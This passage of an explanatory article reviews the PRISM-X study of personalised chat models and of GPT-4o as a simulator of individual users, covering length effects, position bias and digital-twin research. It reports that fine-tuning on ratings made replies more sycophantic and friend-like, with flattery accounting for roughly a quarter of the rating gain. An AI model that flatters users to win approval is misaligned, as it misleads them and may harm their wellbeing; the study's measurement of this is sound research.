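| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 characters |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |

Fine-tuning on the old ratings helped, but personalising added little. In rankings made after the full conversations, the pooled model beat the base model 58% of the time, while the personalised model beat the pooled one only 51% of the time (95% interval 49–53%). The gap looked slightly larger for first replies. When participants chose one of the two fine-tuned models, they chose the personalised one 53% of the time, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. They also rated the personalised model 1.5 points higher, which was significant.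 Asked what they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription, participants offered 43 cents more for the personalised model and 33 cents more for the pooled model than for the base model.

Even this small gain may not come entirely from information about the person, because the two fine-tuned models also had different training objectives. Testing the personalised model with another participant's weights would have separated the two effects, as swapping annotators' examples did for PersonaJudge, but the experiment didn't include this test.

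The prompted model did worse than the model with no information about the user. Its average rating was 59 when the prompt included a summary of past choices and 52 when it contained only demographics, although participants ranked the two versions first about equally often. The prompted model's poor performance is weak evidence about commercial chatbots, which use much stronger models and more carefully designed prompts, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge.

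### Length, specificity and flattery

Length explains much of the difference in first choices. Every extra 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The fine-tuned models' replies were 49 characters longer than the base model's, or roughly eight words. That alone would multiply the odds by

1.57^0.49 = 1.25

The actual figures were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one. Controlling for length reduced them to 1.02 and 1.14, leaving the pooled model with almost no advantage and the personalised model with one that was barely significant. It also removed nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage, because that model's replies were the shortest. But longer replies may contain more useful content, so controlling for length could also remove some real improvement.

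Kirk and colleagues take the personalised model's remaining lead as evidence that personal weights capture more than a preference for longer text. The rankings support this less strongly, since both fine-tuned models had the same odds ratio of 1.19 against the base model once the team controlled for the length of the whole conversation. But that adjustment has a problem, because people may talk longer to a model they already like.

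The team also had GPT-5.4 score the models' replies from 1 to 10 on several qualities. *Specificity* means concrete content tailored to the user, and *relationship-seeking* means acting like a friend instead of a tool. The table shows the change in each quality after fine-tuning multiplied by that quality's association with ratings, as a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

| Quality | Change with fine-tuning | Associated change in rating | Implied gain |
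|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 per point | 2.2 |
| Length | +297 characters | 0.64 per 100 characters | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 per point | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 per point | 0.7 |

These add up to about 6 of the 6.9 points by which the two fine-tuned models outscored the other two. The calculation treats associations as causes, so the shares are only rough estimates. But it suggests that roughly a quarter of the improvement came from flattery and friendliness, which people reward after a few minutes but may be bad for them over months.

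### What two-year-old preferences predict

Between the two studies, the share of participants using language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. Their stated wishes changed much less. When the team showed participants their own 2023 statements about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although 47% made changes when invited to edit them. Personalised guidance was the only kind of wish that became significantly more common, with the share asking for it rising from 42% to 50%.

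The old ratings also kept some predictive value. Participants had given them to answers from 2023 models, but they still improved a newer model's answers to new requests in 2025, about as much in conversations about wellbeing as in others. The tastes they captured must therefore have been fairly durable, but those tastes were mostly shared, since the pooled model did almost as well as the personalised one.

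The small gain from personalising doesn't show that individual tastes had drifted. Personalised reward models gained little on PRISM even without a delay, and 46 ratings are not much evidence about a person. PRISM-X also tests finished policies, so it doesn't measure how accurately the 2023 ratings predict individual choices in 2025. The team has released both sets of judgements, so someone could measure this by fitting a reward model to the 2023 ratings and using it to score the 2025 replies.

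### GPT-4o in each participant's place

To simulate each participant, the team gave GPT-4o their demographics, description of their values and statement about how AI should behave, but not their past ratings. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, the team told it only what kind of conversation to have, and it talked to all four models itself before ranking them. The team compared these rankings with the participants' own in 1,855 trials from 497 people.

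They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order. Four models form six pairs. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D are in opposite orders,

tau = (C − D) / 6

Suppose a participant ranks four models W, X, Y, Z and the simulator ranks them X, Y, W, Z. Two pairs, W and X and W and Y, are in a different order in the two rankings, and the other four pairs are in the same order, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have a tau of −1, and random rankings average 0. Pairwise accuracy is (1 + tau)/2, which is 67% in this example, even though the simulator gets the participant's favourite wrong.

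At group level, the team estimated each model's overall popularity from the human rankings and again from the simulated ones, then correlated the two sets of estimates. The last row of the table, which I calculated from the published win rates, shows the simple rule of always predicting the order personalised, pooled, base, prompted.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Group correlation | Tau | Pairwise accuracy | Favourite correct |
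|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ranking the participant's conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, ranking its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The participant's own ratings | – | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| The same order every time | – | 0.18 | 59% | about 31% |

The simulations reproduced the group's preferences closely but predicted individuals poorly. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it named the participant's favourite about as often as the fixed order did, and its tau was lower. When given the participant's conversations instead, it did better than the fixed order, mainly at picking the favourite. The fixed order has an unfair advantage because it is based on human results that GPT-4o didn't have. But it uses no information about the participant or the conversation, so a simulation of individuals ought to beat it comfortably.

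Some of the errors in the second version arose because GPT-4o was ranking different conversations from those the participant had ranked, not because it misjudged the person. A real person might also change their ranking after four new conversations. The profile is another likely weakness, because the prompt told GPT-4o to rely especially on the participant's statement about how AI should behave. In the original PRISM data, Kirk and colleagues found that what people said they valued was only weakly correlated with how they rated real conversations.

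### How a group result can be right when individual predictions are wrong

Suppose 1,000 people compare models A and B, and 600 prefer A. Two simulators each predict everyone's choice.

| | Simulator with balanced errors | Simulator with a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about people who prefer A | 240 of 600 | 240 of 600 |
| Wrong about people who prefer B | 240 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Individual accuracy | 52% | 72% |
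| Simulated votes for A | 600 | 400 |

The simulator with balanced errors is barely better than chance at predicting any one person's vote. But it moves 240 votes from A to B and 240 from B to A, so its total is exactly right. The biased simulator is much more accurate about individuals, but it moves 240 votes from A to B and 40 from B to A, so it predicts the wrong winner. Simulating a million people wouldn't help, because its net error would grow in proportion.

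A simulator could produce the balanced errors in the table without any information about the individuals, by answering A at random 60% of the time. GPT-4o seems to have been close to this case, since its general preferences were similar to the participants'. Both people and simulators were more likely to rank longer, more specific and more sycophantic conversations first, and to a similar degree.

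However, the group correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 come from only four models, and with four points even a correlation of 0.95 only just reaches the usual threshold for significance. When GPT-4o ranked the participants' conversations, it also put the pooled model ahead of the personalised one, reversing the experiment's main comparison. The real difference was tiny, so this is an easy mistake to make. In a third version, where GPT-4o started each conversation with the participant's actual opening message, the correlation fell to 0.95 and the base and prompted models swapped ranks.

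### Position bias

GPT-4o strongly favoured whichever model came first in its prompt. The order was random, so each position should have held the winner about 25% of the time.

| Judge | Model in first position ranked best | Model in last position ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, ranking the participant's conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, ranking its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

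This is a shared bias, but random ordering kept it from distorting the group result by putting every model first equally often. A fixed order could have distorted the result badly. If the prompted model had always come first and the personalised model last, with the base and pooled models between them, GPT-4o would have ranked the prompted model best in about 34% of trials and the personalised model in about 10%, according to a rough estimate that combines the reported position effects with the models' popularity. People actually liked the personalised model most and the prompted one least.

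Random ordering doesn't improve individual predictions, because each simulated ranking still depends partly on the order GPT-4o was shown. Averaging several rankings of the same conversations, each prompted with a different order, would probably raise tau with little extra effort. This means that some of GPT-4o's poor performance on individuals reflects the procedure more than an inability to predict their tastes.

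### Narrower topics and more agreeable users

The simulated participants also chose different topics, favouring familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only real participants brought up abortion, immigration to the UK, the Israel–Palestine conflict and recent events that GPT-4o's training data didn't cover. Simulated participants' messages were much more similar to one another than real participants' messages were, above all in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people differed most.

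GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages from 1 to 10, and the averages show how different the two groups' styles were.

| Quality of the user's messages | Participants | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Sycophancy towards the model | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |

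The prompt probably caused some of this. It instructed GPT-4o to reflect its assigned traits and preferences while chatting and included an example of a user doing so, whereas real people have no reason to keep mentioning their demographics.

The models being tested also behaved differently in response. Their replies to simulated users scored 0.41 points higher for sycophancy, 0.85 for specificity and 1.25 for opinionatedness. So even if the simulated judgements are accurate, a developer who tests a model on simulated users is evaluating different outputs from the ones real users would see.

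Users and models also influenced each other differently in real and simulated conversations. When a user message was one point more sycophantic, the fine-tuned model's reply was 0.15 points more sycophantic in real conversations but 0.08 points less sycophantic in simulated ones. Relationship-seeking showed the same reversal (0.14 points more in real conversations, 0.08 points less in simulated ones). These effects are small, and the sycophancy estimate for real conversations depends on relatively few people, because 90% of those conversations got the lowest possible score for user sycophancy. Still, the results suggest simulated conversations could become less realistic the longer they run.

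### A better measure of consistency

The figure of 0.57 for participants' own consistency is an uncertain benchmark. The team calculated it by comparing the ranking implied by each participant's ratings with the ranking the same person had given in the same trial. The two were only minutes apart, so the figure doesn't capture changes of mood or mind between days. In the three-day retest of answers that used stored memories, people repeated 68% of their preferences, which would correspond to a tau of 0.36. But if the ratings and rankings are equally noisy reports of one underlying preference, a perfect predictor of that preference could reach a tau of up to √0.57, or about 0.75.

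Researchers who build "digital twins", simulations of particular survey respondents, often use a longer gap. They divide a twin's accuracy by the rate at which the person repeats their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises scores of 0.83 for twins based on interviews, 0.86 for interviews and surveys, and 0.74 for demographics alone. These twins answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, so the results may not carry over to choices between chatbot answers.

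Such scores also need to be compared with guessing. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins built from detailed personal data had an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographics and 0.629 for random answers. The detailed data did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones, though it remained modest.

Like PRISM-X, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that digital twins can perform differently at the group and individual levels. In an experiment on how the framing of a question changes people's answers, the twins reproduced the group result fairly well, with a standardised effect of 0.941 compared with 0.761 for people. However, the correlation between people and their own twins was 0.003. In another experiment, the individual correlation was 0.260, the highest in the study, but the twins'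 group effect went in the wrong direction.

### Stronger and trained simulators

GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and describing a person in a prompt is a basic way to simulate them. Kirk and colleagues present their results as a test of this common method and point to newer ones. For example, *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator trained to work out a user's stance and emotions before replying. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on prediction-market prices and tested on PRISM without training on any individual's answers. It reports that the model was competitive with other methods that were not trained on individuals' answers.

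A stronger model isn't necessarily a better simulator. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites a comparison of 45 models in which even strong models were not consistently reliable. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models than GPT-4o as stand-ins for users. An agent built on GPT-5.5 had to complete tasks by talking to a user and operating software. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. The simulated users were apparently too cooperative, much as GPT-4o was too agreeable in PRISM-X.

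Training simulators to play users made them more realistic. Phan and colleagues trained them on real users' messages, people's own accounts of what they were thinking during conversations, and 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as changing the requirements or refusing to clarify a request. With these simulators, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real people, whereas every model without this training was off by at least 14.9 points. But a success rate describes a group, so matching it doesn't show that a simulator can predict which answer a particular person would choose.
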